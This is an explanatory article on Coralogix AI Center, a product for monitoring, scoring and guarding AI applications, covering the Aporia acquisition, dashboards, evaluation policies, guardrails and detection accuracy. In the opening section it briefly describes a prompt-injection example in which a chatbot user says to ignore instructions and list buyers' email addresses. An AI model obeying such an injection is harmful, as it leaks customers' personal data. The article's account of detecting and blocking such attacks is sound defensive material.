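# Coralogix AI Center: monitoring, evaluation and guardrails for AI applications

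## What is Coralogix AI Center, and how did it come out of the Aporia deal?

Coralogix AI Center is a commercial product that monitors applications built on AI models, scores their inputs and outputs, and can block some of them. The typical application is a chatbot or an agent that sends requests to a large language model. Coralogix, a Boston-based software-monitoring company with Israeli founders, launched the product in March 2025, three months after buying Aporia, a smaller Israeli company that already sold similar tools.

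The product exists because AI applications can fail without any sign of a fault. When an ordinary web service breaks, it usually returns an error code, slows down or stops, and an engineer gets an alert. An AI application can return a fluent answer on time, with a success code, that is false, abusive or full of another customer's data, and ordinary monitoring will show no error. Ariel Assaraf, Coralogix's chief executive, contrasted AI's "shifting gray area" with the clear right and wrong signals of normal software in *Coralogix Adds AI Monitoring to its Full-Stack Observability Platform*, an article on MSSP Alert, a trade site for security providers. Assaraf had a product to sell, but a single conversation is enough to show the problem.

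### One exchange with a chatbot

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot, and a shopper asks whether she can return boots after six weeks. The chatbot looks up the shop's return policy, which allows thirty days, and sends the question and the policy to a language model. The model replies that she has ninety days. The whole exchange takes two seconds, and no component fails.

While this happens, the application emits telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces a running system produces. Observability means using that data to work out what the system is doing. A trace records one request through the system, and a span records one step in it, so the boots question produces a trace with one span for the lookup and another for the call to the model. The second span can hold the question, the answer and the number of tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language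 models process and generate, and model providers charge for them. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and sending telemetry, defines common names for these details so that different monitoring products can read the same spans.

A conventional tool would show this trace as healthy. AI Center can add an evaluation, which scores the recorded prompt or answer without delaying the conversation. The shop first switches on a policy, Coralogix's word for a rule about one kind of problem. The policy needed here covers hallucination, an answer that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. An evaluator, the model or rule that produces the score, then checks the reply. Coralogix describes its evaluators as small language models that it trained to judge the output of other models. If the score reaches a threshold, 0.7 by default, AI Center counts the exchange as a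 problem. The shopper has already read the wrong answer by then, but the shop can find the fault, see how often it recurs and correct it.

A guardrail works during the exchange and can stop it. Coralogix's Python library for guardrails has one function that checks a prompt before it reaches the model and another that checks the answer before it reaches the user. Suppose the next visitor tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and list the email addresses of recent buyers. This is a prompt injection, and the addresses are personally identifiable information (PII). A guardrail could block the prompt, or let it through and block an answer that contains the addresses. Because the check runs during the conversation, a false alarm turns away a real customer, whereas a false alarm from an evaluation only leaves a spurious mark on a dashboard.

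Aporia sold both kinds of check before the deal. AI Center, as Coralogix announced it, began with evaluations only.

### Two companies and a price

Assaraf and Yoni Farin, the technology chief, founded Coralogix in 2015 and built it around the telemetry of conventional software. In the press release on the deal, carried by AIwire (2024), the company listed application performance monitoring, recording of real users' sessions, security-event monitoring and infrastructure monitoring among its products, and said that it charged solely by the volume of data a customer sent in. Customers could already send Coralogix the logs of an AI application, but they got little help in judging whether the application's answers were good.

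Liran Hason and Alon Gubkin started Aporia in 2019, before the boom in chatbots, with a tool for monitoring classical machine-learning models, such as those that forecast demand or score credit risks. These models degrade without obvious signs when the data they process in use drifts away from the data they were trained on. Aporia's software checked for this drift, as well as for bias and faulty data. The company later added guardrails for language models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coralogix acquires Aporia to enhance AI and machine learning observability* (2024), by the time of the sale these guardrails covered hallucinations, data leaks and prompt attacks in real time.

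The companies announced the deal on 23 December 2024. In *Coralogix acquires Aporia in $50M deal to boost AI system transparency*, the Israeli business paper Calcalist put the price at about $50 million in cash and Coralogix shares, an estimate it attributed to the companies. SiliconANGLE called the sum undisclosed, and Coralogix's announcement gave no figure, so $50 million is best read as a well-sourced estimate. Aporia had raised about $30 million from investors including Tiger Global and Samsung Next. Coralogix had raised $238 million, and its 2022 funding round valued it at $900 million.

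Coralogix also promised a research centre, Coralogix AI, under Hason and Gubkin. Coralogix (2024) said it expected to spend tens of millions of dollars on the centre over two years, on "transparency, security, monitoring, governance, and control". All of Aporia's staff would move to Coralogix's offices, and the number of employees would double over the same period. Two months later, Coralogix (2025) made Hason vice president of AI and Gubkin vice president of AI engineering, and again said the two would launch the centre. The two-year spending period ends this month. Coralogix's release on its June 2026 funding round does not mention the centre's spending, staff or research.

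### The launch and the first twenty months

Coralogix launched AI Center on 19 March 2025. Farin told MSSP Alert that it was the result of the Aporia purchase. That would explain the quick launch, since a company with no experience of judging AI output would have struggled to build evaluators in twelve weeks. Coralogix announced four parts. The AI Evaluation Engine scores prompts and answers for quality, correctness, security and compliance, and lets customers write their own evaluators. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) was at launch a set of dashboards on risks such as prompt injection and PII leaks, but the term now also covers finding the AI in an organisation's code. User-journey and cost tracking covers conversation histories, logins and token use. Performance metrics cover slow responses, inaccurate answers and malicious input.

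Cost tracking also had a security purpose. Assaraf gave MSSP Alert the example of a denial-of-service attack that feeds a model excessive input to run up the victim's token use. The application may keep working while costs rise, so a tool that looks only for outages could miss the attack.

SiliconANGLE's launch report, *Coralogix expands AI observability with AI Center for quality and security monitoring* (2025), noted that the release included Aporia's technology. Yet none of the four parts, as Coralogix described them, blocked a prompt or an answer; the evaluators scanned for problems and flagged them. The company's announcement used the word "guardrails" once, in describing Aporia's business.

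The dates below come from Coralogix's *AI observability* (2026), the product's release notes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Coralogix launches AI Center |
| October 2025 | Support for Google's Gemini library and for LiteLLM, software that routes requests to many models |
| January 2026 | Support for LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications |
| 17 March 2026 | Code Agents Intelligence, for tracking what coding assistants cost and produce |
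| 22 March 2026 | Native guardrails; Coralogix reorganises the product and drops the name "AI Observability", which parts of its documentation had used |
| 13 May 2026 | AI Center accepts standard OpenTelemetry data without Coralogix's own library |
| 9 June 2026 | Cost monitoring with suggestions for savings |
| 26 June 2026 | Customers can set a separate threshold for each evaluation |
| 5 July 2026 | Evaluations and guardrails move to AI Units, Coralogix's common billing unit for its AI features |
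| 17 August 2026 | Three sections in the menu: AI Apps, Code Agents and AI-SPM |
| 11 November 2026 | Monitoring of MCP servers, which give AI agents access to outside tools and data |

The notes contain only two entries on AI Center between the launch and March 2026, and dozens after that. Some of the contrast may come from record-keeping, since several of the early entries give only a month. The change of subject is clearer, since nine of the twelve entries dated November 2026 concern Codex, Claude Code or ChatGPT Enterprise, which a company's own staff use, and only three concern applications that a company builds for others. Coralogix introduced AI Center as a check on customer-facing AI, but it has largely become a way for employers to see what their programmers' assistants do and how much they cost.

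### What happened to Aporia's guardrails

The first native guardrails came a year after the launch. Coralogix listed them as new on 22 March 2026, with prebuilt policies for prompt injection, PII and toxicity and the option to write others in plain language. Version 1.2.0 of the matching library appeared on 7 April, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software.

Aporia's own service seems to have continued under its old name for at least part of that year, and perhaps longer. Portkey, whose software sits between applications and language models, has a setup guide for Aporia's guardrails that directs users to their Aporia dashboard for detailed logs. The guide was last modified on 30 April 2026. LiteLLM's *Aporia* is a similar guide, in which the user creates one Aporia project for checks before the model call and another for checks after it. Its sample configuration includes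 a GPT-6 model, so someone has edited the page quite recently. But partners often leave old integration guides online, and neither guide proves that Aporia still accepts new customers or that its servers still run.

In May 2026, AWS Marketplace still offered Aporia's older machine-learning product, *Aporia ML Observability Platform*, at $25,000 for a twelve-month contract. One reviewer there wrote in October 2025 that access now required a full Coralogix subscription, which cost more than Aporia had on its own, that customer support was in transition, and that the product's future had become uncertain. The subscription requirement is hard to reconcile with the listing's stand-alone price. Two other reviewers praised Aporia's support within the following two weeks and mentioned no upheaval.

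By November 2026 the independent directory API Evangelist had marked both of Aporia's products as legacy. Its profile, *Aporia*, describes Coralogix's AI Guardrails and AI observability product as the successors to Aporia's guardrails and monitoring. Coralogix most likely absorbed Aporia gradually, letting existing customers keep the old service while it rebuilt the guardrails inside its own platform. It is unknown how much of Aporia's code survives in the new version. It is also unknown what happened to individual customers, because Coralogix does not appear to have published a closing date for Aporia's service or a plan for moving them.

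Both founders were still at Coralogix when they last appeared in public, and both talked about Olly, an AI agent that answers engineers' questions about their telemetry. Hason was still vice president of AI in July 2026, when he gave a talk in Berlin on putting AI agents into production. The talk drew on the experience of deploying Olly across hundreds of organisations, according to the conference organiser's profile, WeAreDevelopers' *Liran Hason*. Gubkin appears as an engineering lead in an undated customer story by Restate, whose software lets long-running processes resume where they left off after a failure, and explains how his team used it to build Olly. Either man may also work on AI Center.

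The company's priorities also suggest this. When Coralogix (2026) announced $200 million of new funding in June, it said the money would go to Olly and related interfaces for AI agents, data infrastructure and expansion abroad, but did not mention AI Center.

### Who uses it

Coralogix claimed more than 2,000 enterprise customers at AI Center's launch in March 2025 and more than 5,000 customers in June 2026, naming IBM, Tradeweb and JFrog as examples. Both totals cover everything the company sells, and they may not be comparable because only the first is described as enterprise customers. SiliconANGLE's *Observability provider Coralogix nabs $200M investment* (2026) repeated the later total and reported company-wide revenue growth of more than 60% in a year. MSSP Alert's launch article reports Assaraf as saying that AI Center will catch attacks for "its more than 2,000 enterprise customers",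 which could be misread as the number of AI Center users.

The best-known customer names date from before the sale, when Aporia was independent. They include the insurers Lemonade and Munich Re, the delivery company DoorDash, the engineering group Bosch and the car-rental company Sixt. SiliconANGLE also named the study site Course Hero. Some of these customers may have chosen Aporia for its monitoring of classical models rather than its guardrails, and their use of Aporia then doesn't show that any of them moved to AI Center.

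Optiv, a Coralogix partner that runs security services for other companies, uses the Coralogix platform to strengthen those services, according to Assaraf. He said that such firms could now offer AI monitoring too. Optiv may well do so, but he did not say that it had. Another partner, the software reseller SoftwareOne, lists AI Center in its catalogue.

Coralogix named no users of AI Center in its launch announcement, release notes or 2026 funding release, and neither SiliconANGLE nor MSSP Alert named any in their launch coverage. The closest thing to a figure is Assaraf's remark at the time of the Aporia deal that "hundreds of AI teams" already used Coralogix. Those teams were customers before AI Center existed, and Coralogix has not said how many of them adopted it.

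## How does it record AI activity, and what do its dashboards show?

AI Center can show only what an application sends it, so a new customer first adds instrumentation, software that records each model call as a span. In the shop's chatbot, an instrumentation library wraps the code that calls the model. When the shopper asks about her boots, the library starts a timer, passes the question to the model and writes the result into the span when the answer comes back.

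Besides the question, the answer and the token counts, the span can hold the instructions the shop gave the model, the tools the model could use, the user's ID and the reason the model stopped writing. It records both the model the application requested and the one that replied, which can differ. Like any other span, it has a duration and an error status. In an example from Coralogix's *Span attribute inventory*, a user writes "Hello", the model writes "Hi!", and the span records 12 input tokens and 8 output tokens.

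The application usually sends the finished span to an OpenTelemetry Collector, a separate program that batches spans, retries failed deliveries and keeps the Coralogix key out of the application's code. Every span in a trace carries the same trace ID, so Coralogix can show the model call with the policy lookup and the other steps in the request. Customers who don't want to change their code can install a program on the host machine that captures traffic to OpenAI, Google Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and several other services. *OpenTelemetry integration for AI Center* recommends this as the simplest option.

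A customer can easily end up with an incomplete record. Many instrumentation libraries leave out the text of prompts and answers unless the customer turns it on. Most of AI Center's evaluations need that text, as Coralogix warns in *LLM Tracekit*, the guide to its own library for Bedrock. A customer who overlooks the setting would still get charts of cost and speed but could miss problems in the answers. AI Center also reads spans only from the customer's archive in Amazon S3, so spans that exist only in Coralogix's faster search storage do not appear.

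### From llm-tracekit to the open standard

Before May 2026, AI Center depended on llm-tracekit, Coralogix's open-source library, which already used OpenTelemetry. Coralogix's *LLM Tracekit* lists Datadog and Honeycomb as other places the library could send data. But the library stored each message in a separate numbered field, whereas the current OpenTelemetry conventions put the whole list of input messages in one field. A rival product could therefore receive the spans but fail to find the prompt in them.

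On 13 May, AI Center began accepting spans from any library that follows the standard, in either the standard's current format or an older one. A May copy of Coralogix's *Integrations for LLM observability* calls llm-tracekit "legacy", says Coralogix will soon deprecate it, and tells existing users to plan a migration.

The change makes it easier to leave Coralogix. Dynatrace, a competitor, accepts the same conventions, so a customer could redirect its spans there without instrumenting the application again. The old spans would remain in the customer's own archive. But the customer would probably have to rebuild its policies, thresholds and alerts, which are part of Coralogix's product. The standard is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had "Development" status in April 2026, so field names may change again.

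### From the overview to a single answer

In *Monitor your applications*, Coralogix describes an investigation that starts with the whole organisation and ends with one exchange. Suppose the shop runs several AI applications and has started getting complaints about returns.

The Overview covers all applications together. It shows total cost and the change from the previous period, the error rate, response times, and the share of prompts and answers that AI Center flagged, split into quality and security problems. It gives response times as both averages and percentiles. The 95th percentile, for instance, is the time within which 95% of responses arrive, so it can show slow responses that an average can hide.

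The Application Catalog lists each application's models, cost, tokens, response time and flagged problems, and whether it has guardrails. Sorting by flagged problems would bring the support chatbot to the top. The chatbot's Application Drilldown compares its error rate and response time with the whole organisation's, which helps to distinguish a fault in one application from a wider outage. It also breaks down errors, response times and costs by model and lists the policies the chatbot violates most often.

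AI Explorer lists individual calls, which an engineer can filter by model, user, duration, error or evaluation result. An engineer who opened the boots exchange would see the thirty-day policy in the model's input and the ninety-day answer in its output, and would know that the lookup had worked and the model had made the mistake. Since September 2026, applications can also send in users' ratings, scored from 0 to 1, which Coralogix's *AI Explorer* displays as red, yellow or green badges beside the answers. These ratings could help the shop find bad answers that the evaluators missed.

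### What the cost figures mean

AI Center estimates the cost of a call by multiplying its tokens by a price per million. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the boots exchange uses 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens:

- Input: 3,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.006
- Output: 200 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.002
- Total: $0.008

At 100,000 such calls a month, the dashboard would show $800. If the shop had negotiated a 25% discount, its bill would be $600. Coralogix uses providers' public prices by default. In *Optimize AI costs*, it acknowledges that these rarely match what customers pay, because many negotiate discounts or run their own models. Since 26 June 2026, customers have been able to enter their own rates, including separate ones for tokens that the provider reads from or writes to a cache. Each rate applies to the whole organisation,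 so the estimate will still be wrong if two departments pay different prices for the same model.

Six fixed rules also detect waste. One triggers a warning when at least 5% of answers stop at the token limit, because the customer has paid for incomplete answers. Others detect very long conversations, long chains of tool calls, tools that the application describes in every prompt but rarely uses, and missed chances to use caching. Most rules require a minimum amount of traffic, so a small application may get no suggestions.

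### Alerts

Coralogix added five prebuilt alerts in May 2026. Each one covers a single application or component, and customers can change the defaults:

| Alert | Default trigger |
|---|---|
| Errors | More than 5 in 5 minutes |
| Cost | More than $10 in an hour |
| Slow response | Longest response over 1 minute, checked over 5 minutes |
| Security problems | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Quality problems | More than 10 in 10 minutes |

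None of these triggers adjusts to the amount of traffic. Ordinary false alarms could set off the quality alert for a very busy chatbot, while a small shop's chatbot could give one wrong answer about returns every hour without ever triggering it. The cost alert counts only the cost of prompts and answers, although the dashboard's total also includes cache charges. Coralogix's *AI Center alerts and metrics* warns that the problem alerts ignore any custom evaluations or guardrails beyond the first ten of each kind in a category. A customer with many custom policies would have to write extra alerts.

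### Following a fault outside the model

The best practical argument for keeping AI data beside other telemetry is that faults in AI applications often start outside the model. If the chatbot's search for the return policy had timed out, the model might have made up an answer, and a tool that recorded only model calls would show the bad answer but not the timeout that caused it. Coralogix gives a similar example in a marketing post, where one trace contains the prompt, the answer, the evaluator's reason for flagging the answer and a timeout in a search service.

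Since May 2026, engineers have been able to jump from a model call to a recording of the user's session on the website or app and see which screens the user visited around that time. In July, Coralogix added an agent graph for applications in which agents delegate work to one another. It reduces hundreds of spans to one box per agent run and shows which agent called which, what ran in parallel and what each run cost. Since August, each AI application has also had a map of the services it calls, with request counts, errors and response times.

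These links depend on data beyond AI spans. The service map stays empty unless the customer also instruments the surrounding services, and session recordings need Coralogix's software in the website or app. A company that already monitors its other software with Coralogix gets the links with little extra work, but they are much less useful to a company that does that monitoring elsewhere.

### Finding AI that nobody registered

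AI-SPM scans an organisation's GitHub repositories for AI-related code, because some AI applications may never have sent Coralogix any data. A user with access to all the repositories starts the scan. The results list each repository's AI libraries, calls to models and main contributor, and show which applications Coralogix does not yet monitor.

AI-SPM also produces a posture score of up to 100. According to Coralogix's *AI security posture management*, half of the points depend on whether Coralogix monitors all of the applications, and half on whether each application has at least one security policy. If Coralogix monitors all seven of a company's applications and six have a policy, the score is 50 + 50 × 6/7, or about 93. The score measures coverage, so a company whose applications are under constant attack could still score 100. The easiest way to raise a low score is to extend Coralogix's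 monitoring and policies to more applications.

Separate tables rank the users who send the most messages, spend the most, or have the most security problems in their messages. Coralogix calls the last group "Risky Users" and ranks them by raw count, so a heavy user with a few false alarms could rank above an occasional attacker.

### Coding agents, MCP servers and employees

The dashboards for coding agents cover AI that a company buys for its own staff. They first covered Claude Code and Codex, and now also cover Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the chat services Claude.ai and ChatGPT Enterprise. Some of the data comes from telemetry that the tools emit on developers' machines, and the rest comes from the vendors' administrative interfaces, which can provide data for a whole organisation. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can see what they paid after discounts, which is more accurate than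 an estimate based on token counts.

The dashboards show cost by user and model, unused licences, lines of code, commits and pull requests. Since October, the combined view has classed every licence holder as a heavy, moderate, light or inactive user. It also calculates cost per line of code, which is a poor guide to value because a short fix to a hard problem will look expensive.

Coralogix's monitoring measures employees as well as software. For Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, it can split each developer's use between "managed" repositories, which belong to the company, and "unmanaged" ones. Coralogix's *Repository breakdown* explains how a manager can look for repositories with names like "weekend-game", check whether the work happened during office hours, and then raise the matter "with receipts in hand instead of suspicion". An "unmanaged" label doesn't prove that the work was personal,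 because every repository counts as unmanaged until an administrator lists the company's accounts, and outside code that a developer uses for legitimate work can remain unmanaged afterwards.

Coralogix warns that Claude Code's logs and traces can contain full shell commands, file paths and tool inputs. Recording the text of prompts is optional. By default, only administrators can open the coding-agent dashboards, according to Coralogix's *Code Agents Intelligence*. In November 2026, Coralogix added compliance dashboards that show security teams Codex users' sign-ins and IP addresses, as well as the files, recordings and memories that ChatGPT keeps for each person.

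Coralogix added monitoring of MCP servers the same month, such as one the shop's chatbot could use to check an order. AI Center shows how often each tool fails, how long it takes and which client programs call it. It also flags agents that get stuck in a loop or call tools that do not exist.

### Gaps that Coralogix has corrected

Until 10 September 2026, AI Center's tool-call charts showed no data for applications that used the OpenTelemetry conventions and undercounted calls for all others, according to its release notes (Coralogix, 2026). Customers with empty charts had followed Coralogix's own instrumentation advice. Coralogix now counts calls separately in the spans for tools that ran and in the model's recorded answers, then uses the higher count. This count can still be too low if each source misses different calls.

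The storage gap was more serious. Customers can send spans to cheaper storage tiers, the cheapest of which costs roughly 84% less than the most expensive, according to Coralogix's *TCO Optimizer*. Until 12 November, AI Center did not evaluate spans in the cheapest tier or show their cost, and an application that sent all its spans there did not appear at all. A company that moved its chatbot's spans there to save money would have lost its hallucination checks. An earlier version of the documentation disclosed this limit, and Coralogix advised customers to use the middle tier instead.

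The coding-agent dashboards had errors too. Until 30 August, the Claude dashboard left cached tokens out of its input total and counted a model's cost twice when two data sources reported it. Until 22 September, the Cursor dashboard calculated the company's budget by adding up individual spending limits, which could make spending appear far above the real budget. Coralogix told customers to expect higher tool-call and Claude token counts after the fixes, so a chart that spans those dates may show a rise even if use did not increase.

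## How does it score and block prompts and answers, and how well?

Once the boots exchange has reached AI Center as a span, an evaluation can score it. To set one up, the shop picks a policy from a catalogue and selects the applications it will cover. Some policies also let the shop choose whether to check the shopper's prompt, the model's answer or both. AI Center then evaluates every span that arrives from those applications, according to Coralogix's *Evaluations*.

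Scores run from 0 to 1. AI Center labels a score "high" and counts it as a problem if it reaches the threshold, which is 0.7 by default. Coralogix's *Prebuilt evaluation policies* warns that changing a threshold affects only later exchanges. If the shop raised a threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 in June, the number of problems on its chart would probably drop that month even if the chatbot had not improved.

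A high score always means a problem, which is confusing when a policy is named after a good quality. For example, an answer that follows its source perfectly should get a low score for "context adherence".

### The prebuilt policies

Coralogix offers 20 prebuilt policies in six groups. The largest group, hallucinations, has seven. Four of them concern ordinary answers and are easy to confuse. Suppose the shop's returns page gives customers thirty days and requires a receipt:

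| Policy | What the evaluator checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Context adherence | Whether the answer keeps to the retrieved text | "You have ninety days" |
| Context relevance | Whether the retrieved text fits the question | The lookup returns the page on delivery times |
| Completeness | Whether the answer includes everything relevant in the retrieved text | "You have thirty days", with no mention of the receipt |
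| Correctness | Whether the answer is factually true | "Suede is a synthetic fabric" |

A context relevance problem means the shop should fix its search, while a context adherence problem points to the model. None of the four policies is likely to catch an outdated returns page. If the shop had extended the limit to sixty days and forgotten to update the page, the answer "thirty days, with a receipt" would still match the page and leave nothing out. Coralogix recommends the correctness policy for general knowledge questions, which don't include questions about a shop's private rules.

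The other three hallucination policies check for wrong tool calls, answers that ignore the application's instructions, and errors in database queries that a model writes.

The security group covers prompt injection, PII and four kinds of unwanted database query, such as queries that change data when users should only read it. The toxicity group has one policy for toxic language in general and one for sexism. The topics group can keep a conversation to permitted subjects, detect forbidden ones, or flag any mention of named competitors. The user experience group has one policy, which detects answers in a different language from the question.

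The compliance group also has just one policy, for forbidden phrases. The policy probably only flags text that matches a pattern. Coralogix describes it as "blocking or replacing" that text, but an evaluation runs on a recorded answer and cannot change what a user has already read.

### Custom policies and the models behind the scores

Customers can also write policies in plain language. The shop might want to know when its chatbot promises a refund that no employee has approved. The shop would describe the check, say whether it applies to the prompt, the answer or the whole conversation, and list prohibited and acceptable cases, with sample conversations for each.

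The wording of a custom policy matters a lot. The example in Coralogix's *Custom evaluation policies* flags answers that recommend particular investments without a disclaimer, so it would accept a bad stock tip that carries a clear disclaimer. A firm that wanted to stop its chatbot from giving any stock tips would need a different policy.

Coralogix says the small language models it uses as evaluators run separately from the customer's own model. Small models make sense because asking a large model to judge every exchange against several policies could cost more than the original conversation. Coralogix also says it trains the evaluators on each customer's "use cases and policy constraints". That can hardly apply to a prebuilt policy that works as soon as a customer switches it on, so it may refer to the custom evaluators that Coralogix's staff build.

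A single score doesn't show which sentence of a long answer is wrong. *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports that some other detectors, including Microsoft's and Google's, mark the exact words. Coralogix says its evaluators give reason codes with their verdicts, which may make the error easier to find.

### How the guardrails work

Guardrails require changes to the application's code. Developers install Coralogix's Python library, cx-guardrails, and place its checks around the call to the model. A guarded exchange has four steps:

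1. The application passes the user's message to a function called `guard_prompt`, which sends it to Coralogix for scoring.
2. If every score is below its threshold, the application calls the model.
3. The application passes the model's answer to `guard_response` for a similar check.
4. If the answer passes, the application shows it to the user.

When a score reaches the threshold, the library raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program's normal sequence. The developer's code catches the exception and determines what happens next, such as asking the user to rephrase or passing the conversation to an employee. Blocking therefore depends on that code, which could send the prompt to the model anyway. AI Center might still show a "Block" in that case, because Coralogix's *Guardrails* says this label appears when the check detects a violation.

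The library also has a function that checks a whole list of messages, including an agent's tool calls and their results. This is useful for agents, since `guard_prompt` takes only the prompt.

Coralogix offers far fewer policies as guardrails than as evaluations. Its *Guardrails prebuilt policies* lists only prompt injection, PII and toxicity. The PII guardrail covers email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and US Social Security numbers. In the library's description, Coralogix also lists international bank account numbers. Neither list includes names or postal addresses, so a chatbot could reveal where a customer lives without breaking the prebuilt policy.

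For anything else, developers must write their own instructions, as Coralogix's *Custom guardrail policies* explains. A custom guardrail has access to the conversation history, so the shop could use one to compare each answer with the returns page if the application included that page in the messages. Coralogix has not said how well such a check would perform compared with its prebuilt hallucination evaluators.

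Coralogix advertises guardrails that catch hallucinations and rewrite answers, but the library's documentation describes no rewriting and no prebuilt guardrail for hallucinations. The company's product page shows guardrails for hallucinations, topics and database queries, including one that replaces a false answer about the origins of the Python language with the right one. Coralogix's *AI Guardrails in 2026* says the guardrails can rewrite unsafe answers. A customer who needs either feature should ask to see it working before buying.

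### When a check fails

Each check depends on a reply from Coralogix's servers, which may be slow or unavailable. By default, the library waits ten seconds and then raises a timeout exception, which is separate from the exception for a violation. The developer has to choose whether to let the unchecked message through (failing open) or stop the exchange (failing closed). During a Coralogix outage, the shop's chatbot would run without this protection if it fails open and stop working if it fails closed.

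Coralogix's code samples handle timeouts differently. The sample conversation in *Getting started* catches only policy violations, so a timeout would stop the exchange with an error. The error-handling sample in the library's description catches the timeout and does nothing. A developer who copied it and put the model call after it would send the unchecked prompt to the model. Coralogix doesn't explain the choice in either sample.

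Coralogix's 2026 guide recommends failing closed, which means blocking the exchange when a check fails to run, for any application that can use tools. This is sensible, since an agent that can issue refunds can do more harm than one that only answers questions. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library lets the exchange continue when a check fails to run, unless the developer turns on a strict mode.

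### Are the checks deterministic?

Coralogix calls its guardrails "deterministic policy checks". Strictly speaking, a deterministic check always gives the same result for the same input. A language model can do this if the operator fixes the model's version and settings, but it can still make the same mistake every time.

Buyers may take the word "guardrail" to mean a stronger kind of check, one that follows an explicit rule. Splunk, another monitoring company, uses it this way in *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, where it covers pattern matching and fixed rules but not trained classifiers, which return a category and a confidence. Coralogix's guardrails look more like classifiers. They return scores, and customers can adjust the thresholds. Coralogix describes a score near 1 as a violation "detected with high confidence" and a score near 0 as "probably not a violation".

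Comparing a score with the threshold is deterministic, because 0.71 always exceeds 0.7, but the score itself may be wrong. Card numbers have a standard format, so detecting them could rely partly on patterns, but there is no simple pattern for toxicity or for a custom rule about refunds. Customers should expect errors from all of these checks.

### One conversation, two results

Suppose the shop uses the PII guardrail on prompts and answers, and the context adherence policy as an evaluation. A shopper writes, "Can I return my boots after six weeks? Please refund my card", followed by the card number. The guardrail gives the message a score of 0.97. The library raises an exception, so the model never receives the message, and the chatbot asks her to remove the number.

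The guardrail keeps the card number from the model provider, but Coralogix still receives it because the library sends the message there for checking. The number may also appear in the recorded span if the shop has chosen to record message text. The shop still has to decide who can read its telemetry and how long to keep it.

The shopper resends the question without the number, and it passes. The model replies that she has ninety days. That answer contains no PII, so it passes the second check and she reads it. AI Center then receives the span, and the context adherence evaluator compares the answer with the thirty-day policy and scores it 0.82. AI Center flags the exchange because the score is above the 0.7 threshold. An employee could now write to the shopper to correct the mistake. If the shop had set the threshold at 0.85, nobody would have received a warning.

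### What Coralogix and Aporia have published

Coralogix does not appear to have published error rates for its current evaluators or guardrails, and no independent test of them seems to exist. It claims "90% better detection accuracy" than baseline OpenAI models on hallucinations and off-topic content, but doesn't name the models, describe the test or explain what "90% better" means. If it means that Coralogix's evaluators detect 90% more problems, the OpenAI models must have caught less than 53% of them, because 1.9 times 53% is more than 100%. If it means 90% fewer errors, accuracy could have risen from 80% to 98%, for example.

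In the same post, Coralogix says that customers have found more than 2,500 prompt injection attempts "with zero false positives" by using the topic evaluator alone. Someone would have had to check every alarm to know that, and Coralogix doesn't say who did. A topic evaluator looks for off-topic messages, which aren't necessarily attacks. In the post's demonstration, it flags a request for the McDonald's menu. Even if every alarm was right, the figure doesn't show how many attacks the evaluator missed.

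The only detailed numbers come from before the acquisition. In a July 2024 press release, Aporia (2024) compared its guardrails with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding such checks, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Aporia used several small models, each responsible for a different policy, and reported these detection rates for hallucinations:

| System | Hallucinations detected |
|---|---|
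| Aporia | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 94% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 91% |

The release gives no figure for GPT-3.5 on this measure. It also omits the number of examples, their source and how often each system flagged a good answer. The last omission matters most, because a detector that flagged every answer would find 100% of hallucinations. If the test contained 100 hallucinations, Aporia caught four more than GPT-4o. Coralogix has not said whether its current evaluators use Aporia's models, so these results may not apply to them.

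### How reliable are similar detectors?

Tests of other products make 98% look optimistic. Anulum's *Benchmarks*, a page from an open-source project, lists results on 29,320 examples of whether a text supports a claim. The best system listed reached 77.4% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it caught. The percentages are not directly comparable because Aporia used a different test, and the large models on the list are now old. But a system that caught 98% of hallucinations with few false alarms would have far outperformed these detectors.

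The list does support Coralogix's choice of small models. One with 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77.2%, the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is less clear whether special training gives Coralogix an advantage over other small models. *GuardBench* (2024), which tested guardrail models on 40 datasets, found that a general-purpose model of similar size was competitive without such training.

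Vendors also tend to do well in their own tests. In Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, its own hallucination detector came first with 0.77, ahead of Bespoke Labs' MiniCheck at 0.75 and Microsoft's detector at 0.65. The result may be correct, but the conflict of interest is a reason to want an independent test.

A high detection rate can come with many false alarms, so the rate alone can be misleading. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested detectors on emails with hidden instructions and on harmless messages. A detector from Deepset caught every attack, but only 64% of its alarms were correct.

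### How much delay do guardrails add?

Coralogix does not appear to have published response times for its guardrails either. Aporia reported an average of 0.34 seconds in 2024, with 90% of checks taking no more than 0.43 seconds. At that average, one check before the model and one after it would add 0.68 seconds, making the two-second boots exchange about a third longer. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that the first NeMo guardrail added about half a second and raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further guardrails brought detection close to 99% with little added delay.

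These delays are longer than the 50 to 200 milliseconds that Bhavsar recommends for a production system in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide on Splunk's website. Checking a finished answer can also make a chatbot feel slower than these delays alone would, because the application can't safely show the answer as the model writes it.

Customers can measure the delay themselves, since each check appears in the trace with its duration. They should probably shorten the ten-second timeout, because if both checks nearly reached it, the shopper would wait almost twenty seconds on top of the model's own response time.

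### Why false alarms matter

Most exchanges with a decent chatbot are fine, so even a small error rate on good exchanges can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an application handles 100,000 exchanges a month and 1% of them have a problem. A detector catches 95% of the problems and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These are assumed figures, not measurements of AI Center:

- Exchanges with a problem: 1,000, of which the detector flags 950 and misses 50
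- Exchanges without a problem: 99,000, of which the detector flags 4,950
- Total flagged: 5,900, of which 950, or about 16%, are real problems

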